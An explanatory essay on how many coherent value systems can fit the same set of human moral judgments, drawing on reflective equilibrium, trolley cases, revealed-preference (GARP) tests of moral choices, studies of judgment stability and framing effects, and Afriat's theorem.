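# How many coherent value systems fit the same body of human moral judgments

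## What the question asks and how an answer could be counted

People hold moral judgments about many particular cases, but the judgments don't cover every case and some of them conflict. A value system is a set of principles, or a ranking, that gives verdicts on a whole range of cases, including cases nobody has judged. Extending existing judgments into a coherent value system requires filling the gaps and settling the conflicts. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far the judgments determine the result. If they determine it completely, careful extension leads to one system. Otherwise, several incompatible systems, perhaps very many, fit the same judgments equally well, and choosing between them requires some further basis.

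The trolley cases, which Philippa Foot introduced and Thomson (1985) extended in *The Trolley Problem*, provide a small example. A runaway trolley is heading for five track workers. In the switch case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Suppose Anna would turn the trolley but would not push the man. She has never thought about a third case, the loop, in which the side track curves back to the main line. There, the diverted trolley would still reach the five if the one worker on the side track were not heavy enough to stop it.

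Two simple principles fit both of Anna's answers. Under the first, saving the five is permissible unless it uses the one person as a means. By Thomson's test, an agent uses the one only if the agent could not have saved the five had that person vanished just beforehand. The bystander at the switch could save the five without the lone worker, but saving them from the footbridge requires the man. The second principle is Thomson's own. Under it, a person may make an existing threat fall on fewer people, provided the means do not infringe anyone's rights. This permits turning the trolley, which infringes no one's rights, but not pushing the man, which infringes his.

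The two principles disagree about the loop case. The means principle forbids turning the trolley, because the rescue works only if the worker's body is there, while Thomson's principle permits it. They also disagree about a case of Foot's in which a hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but lethal fumes would fill the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. Here the means principle permits the rescue, because it does not use the sixth patient, while Thomson's principle forbids it, because the fumes are a new threat rather than a redirected one.

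| | Switch | Footbridge | Loop | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's judgment | permitted | forbidden | none | none |
| Means principle | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| Thomson's principle | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Permitted only if both principles allow it | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Permitted if either principle allows it | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

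There are four ways to answer the two open cases, and a principle can be stated for each. A preference for simpler principles would rule out the last two rows. It would also favour the means principle over Thomson's, which needs two conditions because the footbridge agent also makes an existing threat fall on one person, and only the shove rules the act out. But one more judgment can reverse which of the two is simpler. If Anna considers the gas case and agrees with Thomson that the hospital must not proceed, she has to add a condition to the means principle, which makes it more complicated than Thomson's. Whether a principle explains the judgments is a separate question, since Thomson concedes that she does not find it clear why redirected threats should be specially exempt.

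Anna's combination of answers is common. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put the switch, loop and footbridge cases to 70,000 website visitors. In the average country, 81% chose the sacrifice at the switch, 72% in the loop and 51% on the footbridge, and the order was the same in every country. Because every participant answered all three, at least 30% in the average country (81 minus 51) must have accepted the switch and refused the push. These figures are only a rough guide to judgments like Anna's, because the participants selected themselves and were asked what the man at the scene should do, which is stronger than what he may do. Awad and colleagues note that many people find it hard to say whether the death in the loop is intended or merely foreseen, so a version of the means principle that depends on intention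 would be hard to apply to that case.

### Judgments, principles and equilibrium

Philosophers call the usual method for Anna's task reflective equilibrium. A person adjusts their judgments and principles to each other, aiming for a state in which they fit, and philosophers call that state reflective equilibrium too. *Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä, 2022) traces the method to Nelson Goodman's work on logic in the 1950s. Goodman held that people amend a rule when it yields an inference they will not accept, and reject an inference when it breaks a rule they will not amend. John Rawls brought the idea into ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

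The process begins with considered judgments, which are moral judgments made with care, adequate information and no obvious distorting influence. Rawls wanted the person judging to have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly, which excludes someone who is frightened, misinformed or likely to profit from the answer. He also excluded judgments made with little confidence, but others disagree with doing so. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), imagines two principles that each give verdicts on the same ten cases. A person hesitantly shares all ten verdicts of the first principle, and shares only one verdict of the second, but with complete conviction. The second principle fits best if she discards her hesitant judgments, while the first has a strong claim if she keeps them. The choice of which judgments to include therefore largely settles the outcome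 before any reflection starts.

In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit her existing judgments, making only minor corrections. In wide reflective equilibrium, she considers every principle she might plausibly adopt and all the arguments for them, and her views may change radically. Norman Daniels, whose version became standard, required that principles and judgments also fit background theories, such as theories of what a person is or what role morality plays in society. Rawls thought wide equilibrium was the kind that mattered to moral philosophy, but he doubted that anyone could fully reach it.

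Rawls left open whether reflection would lead to a single moral conception. In a passage quoted in Mikhail's *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* (2011), he describes the goal as "the conception, or plurality of conceptions" that would survive consideration of all the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* adds that he accepted there might be no single equilibrium even for one person, and that the course of her reflection might affect where she ends up, and then put the matter aside. The standard method also leaves room for more than one result, because it doesn't settle how to choose between revising the judgment and revising the principle when they clash. A Harvard teaching handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), points this out after setting out the method in five steps.

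### Why a raw count means little

The obvious way to measure the freedom that remains is to count the complete systems that fit. Take a list of *n* yes-or-no cases of which Anna has judged *k*, and assume that no answer follows logically from the others. Each of the *n* − *k* open cases can then go either way, so the number of contradiction-free completions is

2^(*n* − *k*).

With 20 cases and 12 judgments there are 8 open cases, and 2^8 = 256 completions.

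We learn very little about morality from that number, because it depends on which cases are listed. Adding a twenty-first case that Anna has not judged raises it to 512. Adding another that differs only in having a loop of track one metre longer would double it again. Kauppinen and Hirvelä observe that freedom from contradiction is a weak demand, because any random collection of beliefs about unrelated matters meets it. Most of the 256 completions are lists of answers with nothing to connect them.

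Stronger demands can cut the number sharply. Some are structural, such as transitivity, which requires that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Comparing five outcomes in pairs takes 10 comparisons, which can be answered in 1,024 ways without ties, but only 120 of these are transitive. Other demands limit how a system may explain its verdicts. Suppose it may use only two features of a case: whether the rescue uses the one person as a means, and whether it satisfies Thomson's condition about redirected threats. These allow four combinations, the four columns of the table above. Anna has judged two of them, so four systems remain, however many cases the list contains.

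The size of this reduction depends on which features are allowed. Adding a third, such as whether the agent uses physical force on the victim, gives eight combinations. If Anna's two judgments still settle only two of them, 64 systems remain. She could reply that physical force is morally irrelevant, and she may be right, but that is a further moral judgment, and critics can ask what supports it. Demands for simplicity and explanation therefore narrow the range of systems that fit, but they rely on views about what a good moral theory looks like, and people's judgments about cases do not supply all of those views.

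### What counts as fitting, and whose judgments

So far every system has had to keep all of Anna's judgments. Reflective equilibrium does not require this, and philosophers do give judgments up. In 2008, for example, Thomson abandoned the verdict that a bystander may turn the trolley, a change Shaver (2011) discusses in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*. She argued that someone who would not turn it onto himself, if he could, cannot decently turn it onto another person. Without the switch judgment, the old principle that killing is worse than letting die accounts for both remaining verdicts. Shaver objects that most people are surer of the switch verdict than of the principle that would overturn it. A person could instead give up the judgment against the push and adopt the rule of always saving the greater number. Each revision drops one judgment and allows a simpler principle than Thomson's original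 one.

Allowing revisions enlarges the raw count. If Anna may reverse one of her 12 judgments, the 256 completions become 3,328, and if she may reverse up to two, they become 20,224. The effect on how many systems survive a demand for simplicity is harder to predict, because one very simple principle may now replace all the more complicated ones that fitted her original judgments exactly.

In a fuller example, Kauppinen and Hirvelä imagine an inquirer, Oona, who believes among other things that hard work deserves a reward, that taxes should provide a good life for everyone, and that economic choices deserve respect. A principle of maximizing total well-being fits neatly if she gives up her beliefs about desert and non-interference. A principle of fair access to advantage, with rules that most benefit the worst-off, fits if she softens those two beliefs and also lowers her view of what taxes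 must provide. Oona chooses the second principle because she trusts her ethical convictions more than her metaphysical belief that nobody is responsible for anything. Someone with the same convictions who trusted that metaphysical belief more could reasonably choose the first. The two would then disagree about how much the state owes people who are poor through their own choices.

The answer also depends on whose judgments a system must fit. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, distinguish intrapersonal convergence, where one person reaches a single end state from one starting point, from interpersonal convergence, where different people reach the same one. A system could fit Anna's judgments exactly, but none can fit everyone's. In the average country in the trolley survey, nearly a fifth of participants would not turn the trolley, and no consistent system can contain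 both their verdict and the majority's.

Counting first requires a rule for combining or discarding judgments, and the choice of rule affects the result. Majority voting on the average figures that Awad and colleagues report would endorse the sacrifice in all three cases, since even the push has 51% support. This would erase the distinction between turning and pushing, although it appeared in every country. Folke Tersman, whose argument Brun and colleagues summarize, proposes instead that people should not start from judgments that their epistemic peers dispute. This makes radical divergence less likely, but Tersman accepts that starting from fewer judgments also makes a unique outcome less likely. In the 20-case example, setting aside 4 of the 12 judgments raises the number of completions from 256 to 4,096.

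### Four measures of latitude

The number of distinct systems is still worth reporting once the requirements for a system are explicit. Two systems are distinct if they differ in at least one verdict, so the number is easy to inflate. Ngo (2019), in *Arguments for moral indefinability*, describes a theory that applies one set of principles when fewer than N lives are at stake and a different set otherwise. A million values of N could give a million distinct systems, although two systems with consecutive values would disagree only about cases with one particular number of lives at stake.

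Counting families of similar systems corrects for this. It requires a measure of distance, such as the share of cases on which two systems give opposite verdicts, and a cutoff below which two systems count as one family. Researchers who simulate reflective equilibrium on computers already compare positions by distance. The number of families has to be reported with the cutoff, because a low cutoff would split Ngo's series into many families and a high one might leave two or three.

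Another measure is the share of unjudged cases on which the surviving systems disagree. It shows how often the choice between systems would make a difference to someone who cannot choose between them. If two systems survive in the 20-case example and differ on one of the eight open cases, the share is 12.5%. If they differ on all eight, it is 100%, though the number of systems is still two. The share also depends on the list of cases, but less than the count does, because a longer list with the same mixture of cases leaves it unchanged.

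Finally, an answer could consider how much is at stake in the contested cases. Ngo argues that there may be many ways to extend principles to unfamiliar dilemmas with no good reason to favour one, and that the clashes tend to arise between small-scale and large-scale views. For example, many people think it is fine not to have children, and many also think human extinction would be terrible, even if it happened only because people stopped being born. Two systems could agree about promises, theft and trolleys and still disagree about whether the absence of all future generations is a loss. That disagreement covers a tiny share of cases, but its stakes could outweigh those of everything the systems agree on. Stakes are hard to measure because rival systems value the same outcome differently. The number of lives affected is a crude measure, but it does not presuppose either system's ranking.

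More than one value system can fit the same moral judgments for several reasons. A person's judgments may be unstable or inconsistent, and many different models may fit even a stable, consistent set. Theories can agree on every verdict and differ in their reasons. When firm judgments contradict each other, there is more than one way to make them consistent. The result of reflection may depend on the order of its steps, and different people start from different places. Anyone who relies on what people would want after ideal reflection, as proposals for extrapolated volition do, must also choose what counts as ideal. Researchers can also use language models trained on human judgments to observe how the same judgments can be extended in different ways.

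## How consistent one person's moral judgments are

A single ranking can fit all of a person's judgments only if those judgments don't contradict each other. The trolley cases are a poor test for contradictions because Anna judged only two, each with two options. A useful test needs many choices with overlapping options, so that each answer limits what the person can consistently say about the other choices. Economists devised such tests for shoppers' purchases, and psychologists now apply them to moral judgments.

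### How choices can contradict each other

Suppose Anna thinks A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. No ranking can fit all three preferences, because a ranking has to be transitive, which means that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Baumann (2022) argues in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. Even if he is right, Anna would have to change at least one of her preferences before a ranking could fit them.

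The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, applies the same idea to a series of choices from different sets of options. When a person chooses an option, she reveals that she ranks it at least as high as everything else on offer, and above anything clearly worse than one of the options she turned down. Her choices violate GARP when these rankings contradict each other, directly or through a chain of choices.

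Suppose Anna has to say how the winning side should end a war. In one scenario, the winning side can let 6 million soldiers die or kill 1 million civilians instead, and she chooses to let the soldiers die. In another, it can let 4 million soldiers die, kill 2 million civilians, or accept the deaths of 2 million soldiers and 1 million civilians, and she chooses to kill the 2 million civilians.

Her first answer implies that 6 million soldier deaths are less bad than 1 million civilian deaths. Her second implies that 2 million civilian deaths are less bad than 4 million soldier deaths. Since 1 million civilian deaths are less bad than 2 million, together the answers imply that 6 million soldier deaths are less bad than 4 million. No ranking in which fewer deaths are better can produce both answers. If she had reversed both answers, they would have been consistent. She would be willing to sacrifice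 civilians when each death saves six soldiers, but not when it saves two.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved that when the options lie along a straight line, as they do when each civilian death saves a fixed number of soldiers, any finite series of choices that satisfies GARP could have come from maximizing a single well-behaved function. So if a person passes the test, at least one ranking fits her answers, and perhaps many do.

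### The war dilemma

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) put a dilemma like Anna's to 1,745 American adults recruited online. Country A is certain to win a war against country B and must decide how to finish it. Bombing B's civilians would make B surrender sooner, saving soldiers on both sides. In the introductory version, 6 million soldiers die if A does not bomb, and almost none die if it kills 4 million civilians. Between these extremes, every four civilian deaths save about six soldiers. The researchers asked participants what they felt was morally right.

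Each participant responded to 21 scenarios in random order. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. In 15 scenarios, participants could compromise by killing some of the civilians to save some of the soldiers. The other six offered only the two extremes.

Each participant went through the 21 scenarios twice, once under each of two framings. In the baseline framing, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts, so neither group had consented to it. In the other, 845 participants read that the civilians had supported the war, and 900 read that the soldiers had volunteered.

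In the baseline framing, 71% of participants committed no GARP violations, and 94% committed seven or fewer out of a possible 152. Simulated participants who answered at random committed a median of 61. For a tougher comparison, Guzmán and colleagues built artificial participants by taking each scenario's answer from a different real person. On average, these artificial participants responded to the numbers exactly as real people did, but they committed a median of 45 violations. A general tendency to save more soldiers when saving each one sacrifices fewer other people therefore cannot explain how consistent the real participants were.

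The 71% includes people for whom consistency was easy. Anyone who refused to kill any civilians in all 21 scenarios is automatically consistent, as is anyone who always saved every soldier. The results for people who chose compromises are more informative, because they had many more ways to contradict themselves. People who compromised in at least one framing also made up 71% of the sample, by coincidence, and they chose a compromise 58% of the time when one was available.

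Among those who compromised in the baseline framing, 59% had no violations and 92% had seven or fewer. They were more likely to have no violations than a perfectly consistent person would be after one random error. When Guzmán and colleagues changed one answer at random in each perfectly consistent participant's record, only 39% of the altered records still had no violations.

The researchers conclude that people maximize a rightness function, which assigns each option a number for how right it is. They argue that conscious reasoning could not have produced the results. The scenarios contain 29 different outcomes, so a person checking each new answer against all earlier ones might have to track up to 435 comparisons. They add that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that satisfy GARP.

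That last claim is too strong. The option halfway between the extremes always maximizes the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved, so a person who always chose it would satisfy GARP, apart from rounding, without weighing anything. On average, participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, which is evidence against this as a general explanation. But some of the people who passed may have followed a habit like this rather than a considered view about the value of lives.

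### A function for the average answer

Guzmán and colleagues then looked for a rightness function that would reproduce the average answer to each scenario. With *c* for civilians spared and *s* for soldiers saved, the function they fitted was

*v*(*c*, *s*) = *α*^(1/*σ*) · *c*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *α*)^(1/*σ*) · *s*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*).

The number *α* is the weight on civilians. At 0.5 the two groups count equally, and above 0.5 civilians count for more. The number *σ* controls how strongly the answer responds to the number of soldiers saved per civilian death. It came out close to 2 in every framing, and at exactly 2 the function simplifies to

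*v*(*c*, *s*) = √(*αc*) + √((1 − *α*)*s*).

Because of the square roots, each additional life saved in one group adds less rightness than the one before, so the function favours compromises. If each civilian death saves *r* soldiers, the best ratio of soldiers saved to civilians spared is *s*/*c* = *r*²(1 − *α*)/*α*. In the introductory scenario *r* is 1.5. With the baseline weight of 0.61, the ratio is about 1.44, which means sparing 2.0 million of the 4 million civilians and saving 2.9 million of the 6 million soldiers.

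The weight depended heavily on who had consented to the war. The last column of the table applies the simplified formula to the introductory scenario.

| Who had consented | Weight on civilians (*α*) | *σ* | Participants with no GARP violations | Compromisers with no GARP violations | Best option: civilians spared / soldiers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 0.49 | 1.98 | 77% | 64% | 1.6 million / 3.7 million |
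| Neither group | 0.61 | 1.99 | 71% | 59% | 2.0 million / 2.9 million |
| Soldiers | 0.80 | 1.88 | 78% | 58% | 2.9 million / 1.6 million |

Individual participants' judgments shifted in the same direction as the average. If consent matters morally, a group that consented should bear at least as much harm as it would have without consenting. Sixty-nine percent of participants met this standard in all 21 scenarios, compared with fewer than 1% of simulated participants.

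The function describes an average, so it is not necessarily anyone's value system. An average of people who always spare civilians and people who always save the most lives would look like a compromise that none of them accepts. The individual GARP results are better evidence that each person has a ranking, but they do not show each person's weights.

Of the participants, 78% gave different answers in their two framings. Most were consistent within each framing, and 49% of them had no violations in either. They had in effect used two rankings, one for each account of who had consented. Guzmán and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people construct a rightness function for the situation at hand, which then fades from memory. On their account, the consistency they measured belongs to a temporary ranking and does not show that people have one lasting ranking that covers every moral question.

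### Greene's objection

The war study also challenged the psychologist Joshua Greene's well-known dual-process theory, which holds that an emotional response produces judgments against harming people, while deliberate reasoning produces judgments in favour of saving the most lives. In earlier work Greene and Fiery Cushman had suggested that the emotional response works as an absolute demand, which people cannot trade against other values. Guzmán and colleagues took this to imply that nobody would choose a compromise in the war dilemma, since every compromise involves killing civilians.

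Greene replied that his theory does not deny that people can make compromise judgments, and that it allows them to respond to incentives. He cited his earlier paper on how people integrate emotional reactions with assessments of the greater good. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, who ran the war study, answered in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that he had missed their main result. They had found compromises that satisfied GARP, and they argued that responding to incentives does not produce such compromises, because the artificial participants had a median of 45 violations. They also objected that the paper he cited had tested only extreme options and did not specify how many civilians a person would think it right to sacrifice.

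The reply succeeds against the version of the theory with absolute demands, because most participants often compromised. It is less decisive against a version in which people combine the two responses. That version could include the same kind of function and predict the same answers, though Greene had not specified such a function. He has since written, in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision". The disagreement is about the mental process behind the answers. Neither side disputes that most participants' answers in a given framing fit a single ranking.

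### Rankings that vary from one choice to the next

The war study asked each question once per framing, so it could not show whether people would repeat their answers. People often answer differently when asked the same question many times, so a single apparent circle in their choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, may be a slip. A test of whether preferences are transitive therefore needs a model of how answers vary. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, criticized an earlier study for classifying people with a numerical index that was not based on such a model.

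*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a study by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, tested three models on the moral choices of 28 people. The weak utility model assumes that each person has one fixed, transitive ranking and sometimes chooses against it by mistake, but chooses the option she ranks higher more often than not. A stricter variant allows only a low rate of mistakes. The random utility model assumes that each choice follows a transitive ranking, but that the ranking may change from one choice to the next.

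The random utility model still rules out many patterns. For any three options, let P(A, B) be the probability of choosing A over B. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* sets out the condition that these probabilities must satisfy:

1 ≤ P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2.

When there are no more than five options in all, choices satisfy the random utility model if and only if they meet this condition for every three options. The upper limit is 2 because a transitive ranking can include at most two of the three preferences in a circle. Suppose someone is equally likely to consult the ranking ABC, BCA or CAB. She then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. The sum is exactly 2, so her choices satisfy the random utility model, but her majority choices form a circle and violate the weak utility model. Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time, B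 over C 90% of the time and A over C 55% of the time satisfies the weak utility model. But she picks C over A 45% of the time, so her sum is 2.25 and she violates the random utility model.

The data of all 28 people were consistent with both the weak utility model and the random utility model. This is unlikely to be luck. With five options, a person whose choice probabilities were set at random would satisfy the weak utility model about 12% of the time (120 of the 1,024 patterns counted earlier). With three options the figure would be 75%, but even then all 28 people would almost never pass. The variant with a low rate of mistakes performed poorly. When Regenwetter and colleagues compared the models statistically, the evidence favoured random utility.

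These people therefore had orderly preferences at any given moment, but they did not stick closely to one ranking. Studies of choices outside morality show the same pattern. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people with damage to part of the frontal lobe chose repeatedly between artworks, brands and gambles. Their answers varied from one repetition to the next, yet a probabilistic model of transitive preference fitted them all. The random utility result means that someone trying to extend a person's judgments may be starting from several rankings, each with its own probability.

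### Answers that change within a week

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured how often people change their answers when asked again six to eight days later. They gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which killing one person would save others, then repeated the dilemmas with the characters' names changed. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should act. On average, 49% changed their rating of a given dilemma, and 14% crossed the midpoint, switching between thinking the agent should act and thinking the agent should not.

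The reversal rate varied by case: only 8% of participants reversed their view on whether a surgeon should kill a patient to supply organs to five others, while 20% reversed on whether to redirect poisonous gas from a room of five workers to a room with one. Over half of participants (54%) reversed at least one of the six judgments, but most of them reversed only one or two.

Reflective equilibrium requires people to revise their judgments, so changing one's mind for good reasons is compatible with it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore brought participants back for a third round, since changes made for reasons should last. But people who had changed an answer between the first two rounds were more likely to change again. Only about a fifth of the reversals came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing a scenario. The researchers acknowledge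 that these checks are imperfect, because people often misreport why they judge as they do.

Some of the variation may be measurement error. Participants can answer an online questionnaire carelessly, and someone who moves from 3 to 5 on the scale may have been undecided both times. This does not explain most of the reversals, because the average reversal was 3.56 points, more than half the scale.

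Hard dilemmas do not seem to produce unusually unstable answers. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, reanalysed data from 127 people who had rated general moral statements, such as whether it is wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. After a year, 10% to 15% had reversed their view of a typical statement, and over a separate gap of two and a half years, 13% to 20% had. These rates are close to the 14% reversal rate for the dilemmas after one week. If people's values were drifting steadily, there should have been far more reversals over the longer gaps. The pattern looks more like fluctuation around settled views, although the comparison is between different questions and different people.

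A reversal rate of 14% is compatible with a single underlying ranking. If people went against their usual answer 7.5% of the time, two answers from the same person to the same case would differ about 14% of the time (2 × 0.075 × 0.925 ≈ 0.14). But people who had already reversed were more likely to do so again, so this underlying rate is not the same for every person and case. People probably hold some judgments firmly and answer other cases almost at random.

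If Anna's 12 judgments from the 20-case example reversed at the average rate, one or two of them would be different a week later. She could keep only the judgments she gives again when asked a second time, which fits Rawls's requirement of confidence, but each judgment she sets aside leaves another case open.

### Effects of the task, the options and the order

Researchers can average out random variation in a person's answers by asking often enough, but this does not remove shifts in a particular direction caused by how the question is asked.

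In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 719 participants in total. The studies compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly to save only a few. Participants rated the direct killing as morally worse when they rated each act separately, but judged the indirect killing worse when they considered the two together. This reversal occurred whether different people or the same people did the two tasks.

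Separate ratings are weak evidence of inconsistency, because a person who sees only one act may be comparing it with whatever comes to mind. Another reversal in the same research avoids this problem by using a matching task, in which a person supplies the number that would make two options equally good and so has to compare them directly. Judging by the numbers they gave, participants preferred the direct killing more often in matching than when they chose between the two acts. A person with one fixed ranking would give the same order in both tasks. Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct moral preferences on the spot, as they do preferences for consumer goods.

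Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, asked 51 students to choose a plan for rescuing people after a hurricane. One plan had a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and another had a 30% chance of saving 33. The researchers changed only the third plan, a decoy that was clearly worse than one of the other two and that most participants did not want. A decoy with a 40% chance of saving 22 people made the first plan look good by comparison, and one with a 25% chance of saving 33 did the same for the second.

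Most students chose the same plan whichever decoy they saw, but in roughly 10% to 20% of pairs, students switched to the plan that the decoy made look better. Switches in the opposite direction were much rarer. With the most effective decoys, 84% of the switches between the two main plans were toward the plan the decoy made look better, whereas random switching would have produced about half. With control decoys that were worse than both plans, the figure was 33%. No ranking of the three plans can explain these switches, because the two main plans were identical each time.

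In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), changing the order of paired moral scenarios shifted philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Participants who saw the footbridge case before the switch case were more likely to judge the two alike than those who saw the switch case first, mainly because their view of the switch case changed. The study tested the claim that philosophers should do better than laypeople because they have thought about such cases for years. Defenders of philosophers' intuitions made this reply to early experiments on laypeople, and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls it the expertise defence.

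The order also affected which principles philosophers later endorsed, including the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means as worse than killing them as a side effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman later called this evidence tentative, because the order affected only some principles, and different ones for philosophers than for other people. If the effect is real, it matters more for reflective equilibrium than a shift in one verdict would, because a principle affects judgments about many other cases.

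Their follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), tested the expertise defence under more favourable conditions. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to reflect, think of arguments on both sides, and consider how they would respond to other versions of the case. Participants judged trolley cases and also chose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants instead saw the same programmes described by how many people would die.

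The wording and the order affected philosophers no less than the others. The effects were no smaller among people who were told to reflect, already knew the cases, said they had held a stable opinion beforehand or claimed expertise on the issue. Fifteen seconds is short compared with the months a philosopher may spend on an article, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of prolonged reflection. But the people who reported stable opinions had presumably done some of that reflection already.

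These experiments compared groups, so they show that the average answer changes but not how many individuals would contradict themselves. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) therefore tested four kinds of framing on the same people in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

### Choosing between consistent framings

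Both sets of results can be true of the same person. Guzmán and colleagues tested consistency within one sitting, with one wording and one kind of question. The instability appears when researchers test people in a different week or change the task, the decoy or the order. Someone could pass GARP on each occasion and still use a different ranking each time.

Whether the rankings conflict depends on how the framings differ. The people who gave civilians more weight when the soldiers had volunteered did not contradict themselves, because consent is a plausible moral reason, and a larger value system could include both rankings by making the weight depend on consent. Few people would accept a system in which the right rescue plan depends on a decoy option that the person rejects, or in which whether it is permissible to turn a trolley depends on which case the judge read first. In those cases,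 the person has to give up at least one set of answers or find a compromise between them. Checking for consistency cannot settle which set to give up, because each may be free of contradiction.

Even the GARP test can give opposite results depending on how the outcomes are described. Guzmán and colleagues showed participants numbers of deaths but ran the test on numbers of lives spared and saved. Suppose Anna faces one scenario with 4 million civilians and 4 million soldiers at stake, and another with 2 million civilians and 8 million soldiers. Both times she chooses to let half of each group die, so 2 million civilians and 2 million soldiers die in the first scenario, and 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers die in the second.

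Her choices are consistent if we compare the results by lives saved. She saves 2 million of each group in the first scenario, and 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers in the second, and neither result was available in the other scenario. But if we compare the results by deaths, she contradicts herself. In the first scenario she could have limited deaths to 1 million civilians and 3 million soldiers, which is better than her result in the second, so by choosing as she did she ranked the first result above the second. In the second scenario she could have limited deaths to 1.5 million civilians and 2 million soldiers, which is better than her result in the first, so there she ranked the second result above the first. We can't tell whether she has been inconsistent without deciding whether morality is about the lives an action saves or the deaths it leaves.

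People have more information when they consider two acts together than when they consider each alone, which is a reason to trust the joint judgments in Landy and colleagues' experiments. But seeing the acts side by side also makes the numbers of lives easier to compare, and may draw attention away from how the killing is done. Someone who thinks the manner of killing matters more than the numbers could reasonably trust the separate judgments instead. Choosing between the joint and separate judgments therefore requires a view about how much the manner and the numbers each matter, which is part of what the value system was supposed to determine.

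## How many models fit the same judgments

Suppose Anna has chosen one framing, and her answers within it are consistent. The rankings that fit those answers can still imply different verdicts on cases she has not judged.

### What Afriat's theorem leaves open

Afriat proved his theorem about shoppers with a limited budget, but the war dilemma has the same structure. If each civilian death saves *r* soldiers, then *r* more soldiers die for each civilian spared. For an outcome *x* that spares *c* civilians and saves *s* soldiers, the equivalent of the shopper's total spending is *rc* + *s*, counted in soldiers. Country A can reach any outcome whose total is no higher than the total for sparing all the civilians.

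Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem as an equivalence. Let *K*ᵢ(*x*) be the cost of outcome *x* in scenario *i*, and let *x*ᵢ be the outcome the person chose there. For any finite list of choices, these four statements are either all true or all false:

1. Some ranking fits the choices, and in that ranking every outcome has a better one close by.
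2. The choices satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers *u*ᵢ and positive numbers *λ*ᵢ, one of each per scenario, such that *u*ⱼ ≤ *u*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ[*K*ᵢ(*x*ⱼ) − *K*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)] for every pair of scenarios.
4. A continuous, strictly increasing and concave function fits the choices.

The second half of the first statement is necessary because a ranking that treats all outcomes as equally good would fit any choices. A function is concave if an outcome halfway between two others always scores at least the average of their scores, so concave functions tend to favour compromises.

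The numbers in the third statement define the function in the fourth. The function's score for an outcome *x* is the smallest value of *u*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ[*K*ᵢ(*x*) − *K*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)] across all scenarios. When GARP holds, suitable numbers exist, and usually many different sets of them work.

Two answers from Anna are enough to show this. In the introductory scenario, where *r* is 1.5 and 4 million civilians are at stake, she spares 2 million civilians and saves 3 million soldiers. In another scenario, where *r* is 3 and 2 million civilians are at stake, she spares 0.8 million civilians and saves 3.6 million soldiers. In the introductory scenario, she could have spared the same 0.8 million civilians and saved up to 4.8 million soldiers, so her second result was within reach there, and every ranking that fits her answers must place her first result higher.

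Setting *u*₁ = 0 and *λ*₁ = 1 only fixes the scale. The inequalities then require that *u*₂ ≤ −1.2 and *λ*₂ ≥ −*u*₂/3. One solution is *u*₂ = −1.2 and *λ*₂ = 0.4, and another is *u*₂ = −3 and *λ*₂ = 1. With *c* and *s* in millions, they give these two functions:

*V*(*c*, *s*) = the smaller of 1.5*c* + *s* − 6 and 1.2*c* + 0.4*s* − 3.6

*W*(*c*, *s*) = the smaller of 1.5*c* + *s* − 6 and 3*c* + *s* − 9

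*V* and *W* both rank each of Anna's answers at least as high as the alternatives she was offered. But suppose she now has to compare two other outcomes. The first spares 3 million civilians and saves 1 million soldiers, and the second spares no civilians and saves 8 million soldiers. *V* scores them −0.5 and −0.4, so it ranks the second higher. *W* scores them −0.5 and −1, so it ranks the first higher. Lowering *u*₂ further, and raising *λ*₂ to match, produces a new ranking each time, so infinitely many rankings fit Anna's answers.

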